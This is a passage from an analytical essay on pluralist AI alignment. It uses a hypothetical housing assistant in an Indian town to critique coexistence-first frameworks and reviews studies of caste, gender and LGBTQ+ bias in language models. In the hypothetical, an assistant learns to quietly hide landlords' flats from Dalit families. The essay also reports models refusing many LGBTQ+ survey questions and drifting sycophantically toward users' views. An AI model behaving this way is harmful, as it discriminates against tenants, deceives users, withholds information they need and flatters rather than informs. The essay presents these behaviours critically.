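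Suppose a company offers a housing assistant in a north Indian town where most landlords refuse Dalit tenants. The custom is realistic. When Sukhadeo Thorat and colleagues tested the rental market around Delhi in 2012, they found that landlords discriminated against Dalits and even more against Muslims (*Urban Rental Housing Market*, 2015). In this imaginary town, landlords pay for the assistant and tenants use it free. A Dalit couple, both teachers, ask it for a two-room flat near their school.

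**Contextual grounding.** The assistant can guess the couple's caste from their surname and present address. It could use the guess to warn them about landlords who have turned Dalits away and to explain their legal rights. Or it could hide those landlords' flats, either to save the landlords an unwelcome call or to spare the couple an insult. The same information supports either choice, so the outcome depends on whose interests the company puts first. Leibo and colleagues recognize part of this danger. They call data about race and other social identities sensitive, warn that models can learn to discriminate by accident, and want designers to keep checking for bias after release. But a check that compared the assistant's behavior with local practice would find nothing wrong in this town, so whoever runs the check needs a standard from somewhere else.

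**Community customization.** The landlords' association adapts a general-purpose model for its listings. It probably wouldn't write "do not show flats to Dalits" in the instructions, because an inspector might read them. But it could get much the same result by training the model on past rentals or telling it to respect owners' preferences. Leibo and colleagues expect competition to help, because a community that fails to police harmful discrimination is unlikely to attract many new users. That could work for an online forum. But if the couple switch to another rental app, the landlords still own the flats, and an app that lets landlords discriminate may attract more of them. Leibo and colleagues also doubt that people could move easily between communities in which they have close ties, much as Okin doubted that women could use the right of exit that Kukathas offers them.

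**Continual adaptation.** At first the assistant forwards every inquiry. In one month it forwards 100 inquiries from Dalit families, and landlords complain about 80 of them. It learns to withhold those landlords' flats from Dalit families. The next month it forwards 20 inquiries and receives no complaints, because the landlords who objected get no calls and the families don't know that flats are being withheld. Rutherford suggested judging a modus vivendi by how much dissent it provokes. The service would seem highly acceptable by that test, but it would have stopped collecting the evidence that might show otherwise.

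Leibo and colleagues know that people can abuse feedback. In 2016 a group of users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to make offensive remarks. They suggest that a system should learn about a norm only from trustworthy guides to it, but someone has to decide who is trustworthy. If the test is agreement with established practice, the couple will fail it as soon as they protest. Leibo and colleagues also cite evidence that people judge whether a text is toxic more accurately when they share a social identity with its author, and a better test could start from that evidence. By the same reasoning, Dalit tenants might be the best judges of whether a remark about Dalits is an insult, though most landlords would disagree with them.

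The principle of **polycentric governance** offers the couple the most. If the landlords' association ignores them, they can complain to the app's developer, the company behind the underlying model, or the state. India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950, and a 1955 law made it a crime to keep someone out of a home on that ground. The law is hard to enforce against a landlord who says the flat has just been taken. The wider protection against discrimination also has gaps. In 2005 the Supreme Court of India let a housing society restrict its membership to Parsis, a small religious minority.

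The number of authorities also matters less than who controls them. If the same families own the flats, run the association and sit on the town council, the couple have three places to complain but little reason to expect a different answer from any of them. Bosnia's constitution spreads power over many offices but bars Jews and Roma from the highest ones.

### What the framework concedes about power

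Leibo and colleagues accept most of the bargaining claim. In the 2024 paper, they say that a society may consider almost any distribution of resources appropriate, and that historical power dynamics "surely often play a role." In the essay, they list several ideas of fairness, including equal shares, allocation by need, reward for effort and "upholding established social hierarchies," with caste as an example of the last. They describe these beliefs without endorsing them. But the landlords' view and the couple's view both count as conceptions of fairness on this list, and the four principles give a designer no reason to prefer either.

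Their account of stability is just as frank. Rules can last because people consider them legitimate, but also because of coercion or inertia, or because powerful people benefit from them and uphold them while others resent them. A critic of modus vivendi could adopt the whole passage. Their example of coercion is the federal government's enforcement of school desegregation, which used force against a local norm and shows that coercion sometimes helps the weaker side. The example also shows why an AI system that treats compliance as approval will often be wrong.

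The voice claim is harder to answer. Leibo and colleagues say that a society can function as long as people who lose collective decisions regard the system as legitimate or "are unable to avoid falling under the remit of its institutions." The couple are in the second position. Leibo and colleagues expect every decision about a shared AI system to leave some groups dissatisfied, and think collective flourishing depends on keeping those groups engaged in society. But here they value inclusion for what it adds to stability, as Fumagalli's realists do. Leibo and colleagues also cite work suggesting that even serious malice between groups does not bring a society down unless its institutions fail. If that is right, stability alone gives little reason to listen to a small and poor group.

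The framework is also vague about who speaks for a community. In practice, whoever holds the account, pays the bill and writes the instructions will do so. In India, the All India Muslim Personal Law Board at least had to claim in public that it spoke for Muslims, and women could contest the claim. The administrator of a housing service need not make any such claim, and the people the service affects may never learn who chose the settings.

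On the standards claim, Leibo and colleagues deny that every practice is acceptable. They note that pluralist societies often rely on widely shared procedural rules and on condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They also want companies that provide base models, which others adapt into specialized versions, to maintain basic safeguards. Developers already set limits like these, such as OpenAI's red lines for ChatGPT. The strong form of the standards claim is therefore as unfair to Leibo and colleagues as it was to Gray.

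These limits may still do little for the couple, because a refusal to rent is far from a war crime. The essay gives the example of a religious baker who will not make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and Leibo and colleagues say that a robust society must often find ways to manage such claims instead of simply rejecting them. That is reasonable when a customer can easily find another baker, but the couple face a custom that nearly every landlord follows. The "broader societal constraints" help them only because Indian law is better than the town's customs. Under apartheid, national law would have required a fair-minded South African landlord to discriminate.

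A commenter on the LessWrong post raised the problem in general terms, finding the picture of many communities living side by side appealing but saying that some things are "moral atrocities full stop". The commenter would push back against a community that considered such things essential to its culture. Leibo and colleagues address relativism in the essay by comparing society to a patchwork quilt, whose patches may have any pattern as long as the stitching is sound. On this view, researchers can study rigorously which ways of handling conflict work. The framework therefore has a real standard, but a caste order can meet it. Turning Dalits away causes little open conflict as long as they look for homes elsewhere, and the couple's complaint would cause more conflict than that.

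Leibo and colleagues could answer that they want more than the absence of conflict. They describe flourishing as people cooperating, adapting and innovating together, and a town that keeps its teachers away from its school clearly does badly by that measure. This is their best argument against the landlords. But if flourishing means the prosperity of the town as a whole, the case for the couple depends on how useful they are to their neighbors. If it means that each resident should have a fair chance to prosper, then flourishing is already a principle of justice.

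### How a local norm changes

Leibo and colleagues anticipate the freezing claim, acknowledging that readers may think appropriateness "an inherently conservative force." They reply that demands for reform often come at least as much from people's sense of what someone like them ought to do as from a calculation of costs and benefits. A Dalit teacher may complain because she thinks a teacher should not put up with such treatment, even if she expects to lose.

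The proposal's account of how norms change distinguishes laws from unwritten norms. Legislatures and courts can change a law on purpose, because a legal system has rules for changing its rules, but nobody can repeal an unwritten norm. People learn what to condemn by watching what others condemn, so each condemnation makes the next more likely. Such a norm may still shift when power or population shifts between groups, or as younger people replace older ones. It can also collapse quickly if many people dislike it privately but stay silent because they fear the consequences of objecting. Once they see that objecting is becoming less risky, some drop the norm, which makes it easier for others to do the same.

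Leibo and colleagues cite Rosa Parks, whose refusal to give up her bus seat in Montgomery led to a boycott, as someone who deliberately broke a norm to weaken it. They add that such attempts often fail because one person cannot change what everyone else condemns.

A new law can change custom. At first, people may obey it only where someone could catch them, and follow their old habits in private. With enough repetition, obeying the law can become a habit too. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence from the United States, where states legalized same-sex marriage at different times, which let researchers show that legalization itself changed attitudes. This suggests having the housing assistant apply the law against untouchability even where most landlords dislike it, in the hope that the custom will change.

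An assistant that follows custom would work in the opposite direction. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations tend to maintain established norms and that newcomers adopt them. An AI system is a newcomer that can arrive in many places at once. It may also remove chances for people to break a norm. A landlord who would have rented to the couple if they had come to his door never meets them, because the assistant has inferred from his neighbors' complaints that he would mind. Other landlords who privately dislike the custom then have one fewer example to encourage them.

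*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) describes a related risk. Designers can train a machine to follow social norms using texts such as children's stories, but stories from ten or twenty years ago may contain ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned. A machine that cannot keep up may prolong a norm that was about to disappear. Continual adaptation is a good answer to this problem and one of the framework's advantages over training a model once. But a system that keeps learning adapts to the people who give it feedback, and in the imaginary town those people are mostly landlords.

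The precautions against abuse can also delay reform. With Tay in mind, Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system could learn a new norm but wait to act on it until the norm has passed safety tests. This would give a company time to spot a prank, but it would also keep the old norm in force for a while after reformers had begun to win. Designers could treat pranks and reforms differently, for example by applying a change at once when it brings the system into line with a law against discrimination.

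The framework's larger difficulty is that it treats rapid change as both a danger and a means of reform. The essay aims to reduce the risk of "destabilizing conflict cascades," while the 2024 paper counts cascades of sanctions among the ways people overturn entrenched norms. The Montgomery boycott was both a serious conflict and a successful reform. To decide whether an AI system should calm such a conflict or leave it alone, a designer has to judge the protesters' demands, and a concern for stability is not enough to do that.

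### Would a universal standard be less coercive?

Leibo and colleagues counter that trying to find one correct set of values and build it into AI "risks becoming coercive" because it treats people who do not fit the chosen model as mistaken. They also doubt that anyone can write neutral principles, since even a short list will contain assumptions from its writers' culture. The history of empire supports their argument, since British officials in India and the founders of Canada's residential schools also claimed to be helping the people they ruled. If a few companies write the ethics of AI systems that people use everywhere, they will hold a similar kind of power.

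Decolonial critics of AI make the same point. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argued in *Decolonial AI* (2020) that AI development repeats colonial patterns, and Isaac later co-authored the appropriateness theory. In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), Kush Varshney of IBM compares how models are currently trained in values to how colonial powers changed the beliefs of the people they ruled. He wants developers to open their models to other traditions and draws on the Hindu concept of *viśeṣa-dharma*, or right and wrong for a particular person in a particular context. The journalist Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI* (2025), compares leading AI companies to empires because they take other people's data and labor and say they are serving humanity.

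These writers support Leibo and colleagues against a single standard, but their concern with ownership also applies to the appropriateness framework. Under that framework, the provider of the base model remains responsible for the fundamental safeguards, while communities adjust what Leibo and colleagues call secondary aspects. Coulthard objected to much the same arrangement in Canada's recognition of Indigenous nations. A community can escape a provider's authority by running a downloaded model on its own computers, but the landlords' association can do that too.

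Caste also shows why a local tradition is a poor substitute for a standard. In Hindu thought, a person's particular duties traditionally included caste duties. Ambedkar, who was born a Dalit, argued in *Annihilation of Caste* (1936) that Hindus could not abolish caste without rejecting the authority of the scriptures that supported it. Fourteen years later, the constitution he had steered through the assembly abolished untouchability. A rule against caste discrimination in AI could therefore draw on Indian ideas rather than Californian ones. It would override the landlords' version of local values in favor of one that many Indians fought for.

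The rule would still coerce the landlords into renting to people they want to avoid. But the couple are already coerced, because the landlords' custom restricts where they can live. The counter-charge shows that universal standards need limits and that people outside a few companies should help write them, but not that leaving the matter to the town would be less coercive.

### Norms that the weaker side helps to write

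Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues share the framework's doubts about a single set of human values but say more about how people should choose the rules. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they criticize the idea that AI should satisfy everyone's combined preferences. They argue that people's preferences are often incomplete or hard to compare, and that adapting to an oppressive environment can distort them. They also argue that no company has an incentive to build an impartial planner for humanity, and that an attempt to build one would probably end in a "tyranny of creator values." They propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those norms.

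They consider two ways to tell whether the resulting agreement is fair. One requires everyone to gain compared with a fair starting position. In Nash's terms, the couple's present fallback is a distant flat at a high rent, so they might gain from a rule that opened a tenth of the town's flats to Dalits. But a fair starting position would not include the advantage that landlords get from caste, so a deal that took this advantage for granted would fail the test.

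On the other, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find more promising, designers must be able to justify the norms to each person on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. The couple can reasonably reject a rule that excludes them because of their birth. A landlord might object that his neighbors will shun him if he rents to Dalits. This is a real burden, but a rule that binds every landlord reduces it, since the neighbors would have to rent to Dalits too. The test therefore favors the couple. It draws on Rawls and on T. M. Scanlon, another philosopher of fair agreement, so adopting it means giving up the idea that peace can come first and justice later.

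Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a remedy for one-sided feedback. Developers often train models on the judgments of paid annotators, and if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will "almost certainly cause harm." Developers could choose annotators from the people the harm affects most. Where disagreement is serious, they could even give all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. For the housing assistant, this would mean asking Dalit tenants whether it may hide flats from them, and letting their answer outweigh the landlords' complaints. Applying the rule to every decision would give anyone with a loud enough objection a veto, so the rule is best kept for cases in which one group bears nearly all the harm.

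The proposal's weak point is that it doesn't always require people to actually agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow developers to follow norms to which people *would* agree, because real negotiations are slow and expensive. The developer then has to imagine the negotiation, and people without a voice are again left out. Leibo and colleagues float the similar idea of having AI systems play the part of people who are hard to reach, though they add that consulting the real people may still help them see the result as legitimate. A more basic reason to consult real tenants is that, unlike simulated ones, they can reject the offer, organize others and bargain again.

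Critics who study public participation in AI ask how much power the participants get. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues warn that companies can consult communities for show without changing who makes the decisions. Harini Suresh and colleagues argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024) that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model meant for every purpose. They see more promise in participation that shapes the shared rules and infrastructure of a particular field, or decisions about a particular use. This supports the local emphasis of Leibo and colleagues, but it would give the people a system affects a share of control. In the imaginary town, the landlords' association currently has all the control because it is the customer. Tenants' groups and Dalit organizations could instead help set common rules for every listing service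 and see records of which flats each service had withheld.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, is an example of customization working well in better conditions. Volunteers recorded about 300 hours of speech in ten days to help it develop software that could recognize spoken Māori. Te Hiku kept control of the recordings and refused to give them to large technology companies, because it feared that outsiders would profit from a language that New Zealand's schools had once punished children for speaking. A universal standard written abroad would have added little to this project and might have hindered it.

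Te Hiku's choices mainly affected people who spoke the language or wanted to learn it, while the landlords' association would use the same freedom to control other people's access to homes. A company that offers customization could therefore give communities wide latitude over language, tone and customs that mainly affect their own willing members, and much less over rules that burden people who had no part in choosing them. It would still need to take some care with customs inside a community, since Shah Bano and Julia Martinez were members of the communities whose rules they challenged.

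## What AI models say where local norms are unequal

The housing assistant and its town are imaginary, but researchers have tested real AI models on caste, gender and sexuality. Their results are easy to misread because an unequal norm can affect a model's answers in several ways. A model may repeat a stereotype from its training data unprompted. It may adapt to local norms, for example by expressing less support for gay rights to a Saudi user than to a Canadian one. Or it may describe a norm without endorsing it, for example by reporting that most Saudis disapprove of homosexuality. Coexistence-first design calls for adaptation, so only tests of adaptation bear on it directly. Even those tests don't show what developers intended, and none of the tests below covers a system that follows the appropriateness framework.

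### Stereotypes that nobody asked for

Dhiraj Singha was applying for sociology fellowships in Bengaluru when he asked ChatGPT to polish his English. Christopher reports in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* that ChatGPT also changed his surname from Singha, which signals that he is Dalit, to Sharma, which suggests a privileged caste. The application had not mentioned his surname, so ChatGPT had apparently guessed it from the "s" in his email address.

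The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes a similar pattern across thousands of prompts. When researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to complete a sentence about who a sewage cleaner is, it often answered "Dalit," and when they asked who is clever, it overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin," the highest-ranking caste. The first answer could reflect either bias or demographics, since most of India's sewer cleaners are Dalits, but no comparable fact justifies the second.

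*AMBEDKAR* (2025) has the same ambiguity. It found that DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o favored dominant castes when filling blanks in sentences. But one answer that it lists as harmful may just describe history. The answer names the Kshatriyas, the traditional warrior caste, as the group whose physical power made them India's nobility.

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions whose only right answer is "unknown." A model reads a short story about two people and is asked, for example, which of them is a criminal, but the story gives no information that could settle the question. Some versions name each person's group, and others only hint at it, for example by mentioning that one person wears a janeu, the sacred thread of Brahmins. The bias score is the number of answers that fit the stereotype minus the number that go against it, divided by the number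 of questions. A model that answers "unknown" 20 times in 100, follows the stereotype 70 times and contradicts it 10 times scores 0.6.

That was the average caste score of the eight open-weight models (which anyone can download) when the stories gave only hints. The corresponding average was 0.43 for poverty and wealth and 0.11 for religion. Three commercial models did better overall, but Claude 4.5 Haiku still scored 0.23 on caste and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. When Vedula and colleagues added fairness instructions and five worked examples to the prompt, the open-weight models' average across all topics fell from 0.31 to 0.06, but their caste score fell only to 0.23. The commercial models were small, inexpensive versions, and each answered just 600 questions, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. They do show that a model can learn to avoid a stereotype when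 it sees the word "Muslim" and still follow it when the story mentions someone who prays five times a day.

Gender bias in AI models depends on the task and the language. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. Using prompts that didn't mention gender, they then asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, to write scripts and other media about a person doing each one. On a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women), the models' choice of main character was 0.72 points more male than their own answers to direct questions about the same roles. The shift was clear in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not statistically significant when the prompts about India, Kenya and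 Nigeria were in English, so a company that tested only in English would probably miss it.

A coexistence-first pluralist could not defend these scripts as respect for local norms, because the share of male characters was higher than the share of men local people say do the work. It was closer to the share in film and television, where about three-quarters of characters are male. Nobody in India, Kenya or Nigeria chose this bias, and few people can notice it. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025) points out that the public can argue about a film or an advertisement, whereas an AI model's stories mostly appear in private conversations. A girl who asks for a story in Hindi about an engineer and gets a man each time has no way of knowing that other girls get the same. Fazelpour and Magnani worry that such stories can narrow what people imagine they could become.

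### Describing a norm without endorsing it

When Kazemi and colleagues asked models directly who most often does a job in a given country, the answers followed the survey fairly closely, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five models that developers had not tailored to one country. The models could therefore reflect that Indian respondents, unlike American ones, see secretaries as mostly men. The survey is a rough guide to what each country thinks, because the respondents came from Facebook advertisements and only 30 were American. But the question was about who does each job, not who should, so a model could answer it correctly without taking a side.

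Accurate descriptions of local norms often help the weaker party. A gay man moving to a conservative city needs to know how his neighbors are likely to react, and a Dalit couple need to know which districts will turn them away. Models sometimes withhold this information. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined 29 sensitive survey questions and found that models refused 42% of the time on those about LGBTQ+ people, although the answers they did give were reasonably accurate. On gender equality they refused only 22% of the time but answered badly. A refusal leaves a gay user with less information about the danger he faces, even though it may look like respect for gay people.

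A model's description of local norms can also be out of date. One prompt in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asks how Argentine adults in 2017 would have rated homosexuality on a ten-point scale from never to always justifiable. As the title indicates, models represent differences between countries better than changes over time. A system that relied on outdated information to adapt to a country's norms could prolong the old ones, as could a robot trained on old children's stories.

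### Changing the answer to suit the user

*Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers* (Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of adaptation, from February 2024. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, eight hostile statements, such as "being gay is immoral" and "gay people should not marry". They sent each statement alone and then with each of four introductions, in which the user said they lived in Russia, lived in Saudi Arabia, were an Orthodox Christian or were a conservative Muslim. They repeated each version ten times on both systems, which produced 800 answers, and measured what share of the words openly supported LGBTQ+ people.

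Support made up 14% of ChatGPT's words with no introduction, but 11% for the user in Russia, 9% for the user in Saudi Arabia and about 8% for each religious user. Bard's share was 54% with no introduction and stayed at 54% for the users in both countries, but fell to 28% for both religions. Open hostility never exceeded 2% of either chatbot's words. In place of the lost support, both chatbots mostly gave more background on the user's religion or country, or said more about the variety of opinions. ChatGPT often urged respect for diverse views, and in some informal trials it said the same to users who supported gay rights.

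These percentages can mislead because Bard wrote longer answers when it knew something about the user. It wrote about 5,700 supportive words when users gave no introduction, about 9,700 for users in Russia, and about 3,800 for conservative Muslims. Bard therefore argued more with people in Russia and less with people who stated a faith. It also relied on human rights far more than ChatGPT did. The two companies evidently made different choices about how their models should answer, and users had no part in either.

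Later work separates adaptation from description more carefully. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. They used seven languages and covered thirteen combinations of language and country. Each prompt had four versions. One gave no country, one said where the user was from, one told the model to answer as a person from that country, and one asked it to predict such a person's answer. The table shows how much closer each version brought the model to the survey results, compared with its answer to the plain question in English. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the model moved further away.

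| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The second column of numbers is the real test of adaptation, because the user has only said where they are from and has not asked for a local answer. Answers there moved only slightly toward local opinion. GPT-5.4's distance from the survey results fell from 0.343 to 0.336, but it was as low as 0.270 when the model had to predict a local person's answer. GPT-5.4 could therefore predict local opinion more closely than it followed it when answering the user, as one would want from a model that can describe a norm without adopting it.

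GPT-5.4's answers changed by an average distance of 0.166 when it was told the user's country, but they did not move consistently toward what people there believe. The averages may also hide larger effects on the subjects that matter most here, since Wedgwood and colleagues found that models moved toward local opinion mainly on questions about religion, gender roles and work. The test used multiple-choice questions, so it cannot show whether newer models still soften their support for gay people in conversation, as ChatGPT and Bard did in 2024.

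A model that ignores the user's country is not neutral either. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) found that models' answers to survey questions resemble those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reviews similar findings and adds a comparison of 19 models in which ideology varied with the developers' region. These findings support Leibo and colleagues' complaint that a single standard would spread a few developers' values. But they only weakly support adapting to local norms, because replacing a Californian default with a Saudi government's default would not give a gay Saudi any more say.

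### Whose views a national average leaves out

One proposal for making models fairer, called distributional pluralism, is to match their answers to the spread of opinion in a population. If 30% of people hold a view, the model should express it about 30% of the time. This appears to treat everyone equally, since each person's opinion has the same weight.

Suppose the town with the housing assistant has 100 adults, 20 of them Dalits. Seventy of the other 80 think a landlord may refuse Dalit tenants, while the remaining ten and all the Dalits think he may not. A model that matches the town's opinions will side with the landlords seven times in ten, and a model that always gives the most common answer will side with them every time. The Dalit couple will therefore hear mostly, or only, a view that every Dalit in town rejects. The first model reflects the town's opinions accurately, but it gives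 each person in the larger group that enforces the custom the same weight as each person who has to live with it.

Surveys can also miss the people with most to lose. Wedgwood and colleagues followed ordinary practice and left out respondents who gave no substantive answer. If half the Dalits in the town are too nervous to answer, measured support for the landlords rises from 70% to 78%, although nobody has changed their mind. The same could happen with questions about homosexuality in a country that punishes it. Critics of modus vivendi will recognize the mistake of treating silence in these surveys as acceptance.

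In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) raise the prior question of how to define the population. The couple's prospects depend on whether a developer matches a model to the town, to India as a whole, or to the people landlords turn away. Ratto and colleagues draw on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who studied how some social positions carry more authority than others to decide which views count. They suggest that developers disclose whose views a model represents, and weight those views by considerations such as expertise and fairness as well as by how many people hold them. They acknowledge that statistics cannot settle these policy choices.

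Smaller groups do not solve the problem. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on their knowledge of 6,919 Reddit communities. Given a description of a community and about four comments, the best model picked the comment its members preferred only 40% of the time. Accuracy dropped for small communities, and models had particular difficulty with minority views inside a community. The benchmark also measured preference by members' own votes. If somebody stopped posting because others kept voting her down, her views would barely show in that measure, just as Shah Bano's would barely have shown in the average opinion of Indian Muslims in 1985.

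At the other extreme, a model could adapt to each person separately. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this would reproduce the existing spread of opinion while challenging nobody. The model would tell the landlord that his caution is understandable and the couple that they deserve better. Its answers would look balanced in total, but the landlord would never hear the couple's argument. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models tended to move toward the user's view on contested questions and seldom gave good reasons for changing position. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to make disagreement visible, which is close to what Mouffe wants from politics.

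### When people learn from a model that learns from them

A model that matches people's current opinions may also influence their later ones. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and then learns from what they say next. The paper uses "lock-in" for a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge.

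Their mathematical model has N members, one AI system and N − 1 users, all estimating an unknown quantity. Each user makes their own noisy observations and consults the AI, which makes no observations and combines what the users tell it. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. The users treat the AI as an independent source, without realizing that its answer already includes their own opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice and pass their inflated confidence back to the AI in the next round.

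This does lasting damage only above a threshold. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, the users' own observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes ever more confident and never reaches the truth. With 100 users and both trust weights at 0.1, one unit of confidence from a user adds 0.1 to the AI's confidence. That in turn adds 0.01 to the confidence of each of the 100 users, or one unit in total. With slightly more trust, each round adds more confidence than the one before.

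Giving each community its own model would not be a complete solution. Qiu and colleagues note that personalization replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. The threshold is higher for a smaller group, and with ten users the two weights would have to exceed about 0.32 instead of 0.1, but people may well trust a model that represents their own community that much.

In a simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions on a controversial topic, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played an expert authority whose opinions came from the group itself. On all four topics, the group's views began divided and converged near one end of the scale. The result held over eight runs, but it shows how a small language model behaves when told to trust an authority. People may be less willing to change their views.

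Qiu and colleagues also analyzed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

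The study offers a plausible mechanism for the freezing claim but not much proof. Its mathematical model assumes that there is a true answer and that everyone's observations are equally good, so it leaves out differences in power, such as those between landlords and tenants. A loss of variety in opinion also doesn't always hurt the weak. For example, opinion about slavery is far less varied than it was in 1800, and that is progress. To show entrenchment, researchers would have to find out whose views disappear, ideally by giving some people an AI model that adapts to local opinion and others one that does not.

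### Would a floor exclude hierarchy?

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think adaptation to local values should stop at a fixed floor. In their view, an AI system should aim to be competent, meaning it tracks reality well enough to solve the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above that floor, they want it to adapt freely on matters such as language, manners and holidays. They would also let it adapt on serious disagreements where no outside test proves either side right, such as individualism versus family loyalty. But it should not treat bribery as acceptable just because bribery is normal locally. They argue that a model that faithfully reproduced every group's usual opinion of women or outsiders would offer a choice of biases rather than end bias.

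They support this with survey figures on how common harmful norms are. Roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that people often get jobs through personal connections, and fewer than half in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe is never justifiable. Among Europeans, 68% agree that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. About 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, and about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Kazeev and Phan estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries where majorities reject homosexuality.

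Several of these figures measure behavior rather than approval. A Lebanese graduate who says jobs go to people with connections may be complaining. The gap between 80% of children and 30% of adults suggests that many parents hit or threaten children without believing they have to. An AI system that copied practice would therefore be harsher than one that copied opinion. Kazeev and Phan partly make this point when they call favoritism a rational adaptation to bad institutions and argue that people aspire to something better. Still, the figures show that local norms are often bad for the people with the least power.

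The floor would help in many cases. A housing assistant that hid flats from the Dalit couple would deceive them and help landlords break Indian law. A model could not tell a user that homosexuality is a disease or that women cannot do mathematics, because both claims are false. Many hierarchies depend on false claims like these, and the floor rules them out without any theory of equality, much as Rossi's radical realism tries to do.

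The floor does not exclude a hierarchy that is lawful and that everyone describes honestly. Suppose a Muslim father in India asks how his estate will pass to his son and daughter. A competent, accurate, honest and lawful answer is that the son will get twice as much. A good assistant might add that he can make equal gifts while he is alive, but the floor gives it no reason to favor them. Apartheid's laws would be a harder case still. Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law as the predictable and impersonal application of rules, which an observer can assess without judging what the rules say, and a government could apply racial laws very predictably.

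They reply that lawfulness does not mean obeying every statute, and that developers can still refuse lawful requests that would do harm. Both replies are sensible, but the four parts of the floor include neither the injustice of a statute nor the harm of a request, so some other standard has to identify them. They also accept that companies will leave things out when a law requires it, provided the companies read the law narrowly and disclose the omission where they can. In a country that bans positive portrayals of gay people, a model could then omit gay couples from its stories and remain above the floor. King's test, under which a majority must itself obey the laws it imposes on a minority, would catch more of these cases.

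Kazeev and Phan expect critics to say that the floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment. They grant that any defense of it comes from some tradition, but answer that the floor is set apart by the kind of test each part has to pass. A claim is accurate if it matches reality, advice is competent or not depending on its results, and a model is honest if its internal estimates support its statements. None of these tests depends on what a population prefers. Kazeev and Phan add that people need accurate information and predictable rules for almost any goal.

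This is a good answer about accuracy, because the truth about a job is as useful to people without connections in Beirut as it is to people in Boston. It is less convincing about competence, because somebody has to choose which results count, and Kazeev and Phan leave that choice to the user. Where the law allows it, a competent assistant could therefore help a landlord keep Dalits out of his building.

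The answer also creates a problem for their own position. To defend the floor as more than Western opinion, they say that values such as gender roles have no external test. But they say models should adapt to local values where no external test proves one side right and both sides respect the floor. By that rule, a model may adapt to a lawful and honestly stated preference for obedient wives. Yet they say the floor keeps AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence. The floor can prevent this where these practices break the law, rest on false claims or defeat the user's own aims, but not simply because they treat some people as inferior.

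Kazeev and Phan also reject Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that everyone affected should negotiate an AI system's norms, because people with harmful values might write them into the agreement. The risk is real, but Kazeev and Phan's floor would not remove it. Vicsek and colleagues instead recommend human rights as the limit on cultural adaptation. This would cover the daughter's inheritance and apartheid, since human rights include equal treatment. It also brings back the charge of Western bias. Vicsek and colleagues reply, following the political scientist Jack Donnelly, that human rights grew out of modern markets and states rather than Western culture. A developer who adds equal treatment to the floor could also cite Ambedkar and the Muslim women who campaigned against triple talaq. But the developer would then be defending a principle of justice and could no longer claim that the floor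 rests only on external tests.

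## National versions of ChatGPT

Kazeev and Phan want AI companies to adopt a floor. OpenAI already has one for the versions of ChatGPT it adapts to individual countries. By February 2026 it was testing a version for students in Estonia and preparing another for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both are community customization with a state or its schools as the customer.

### What can vary between countries

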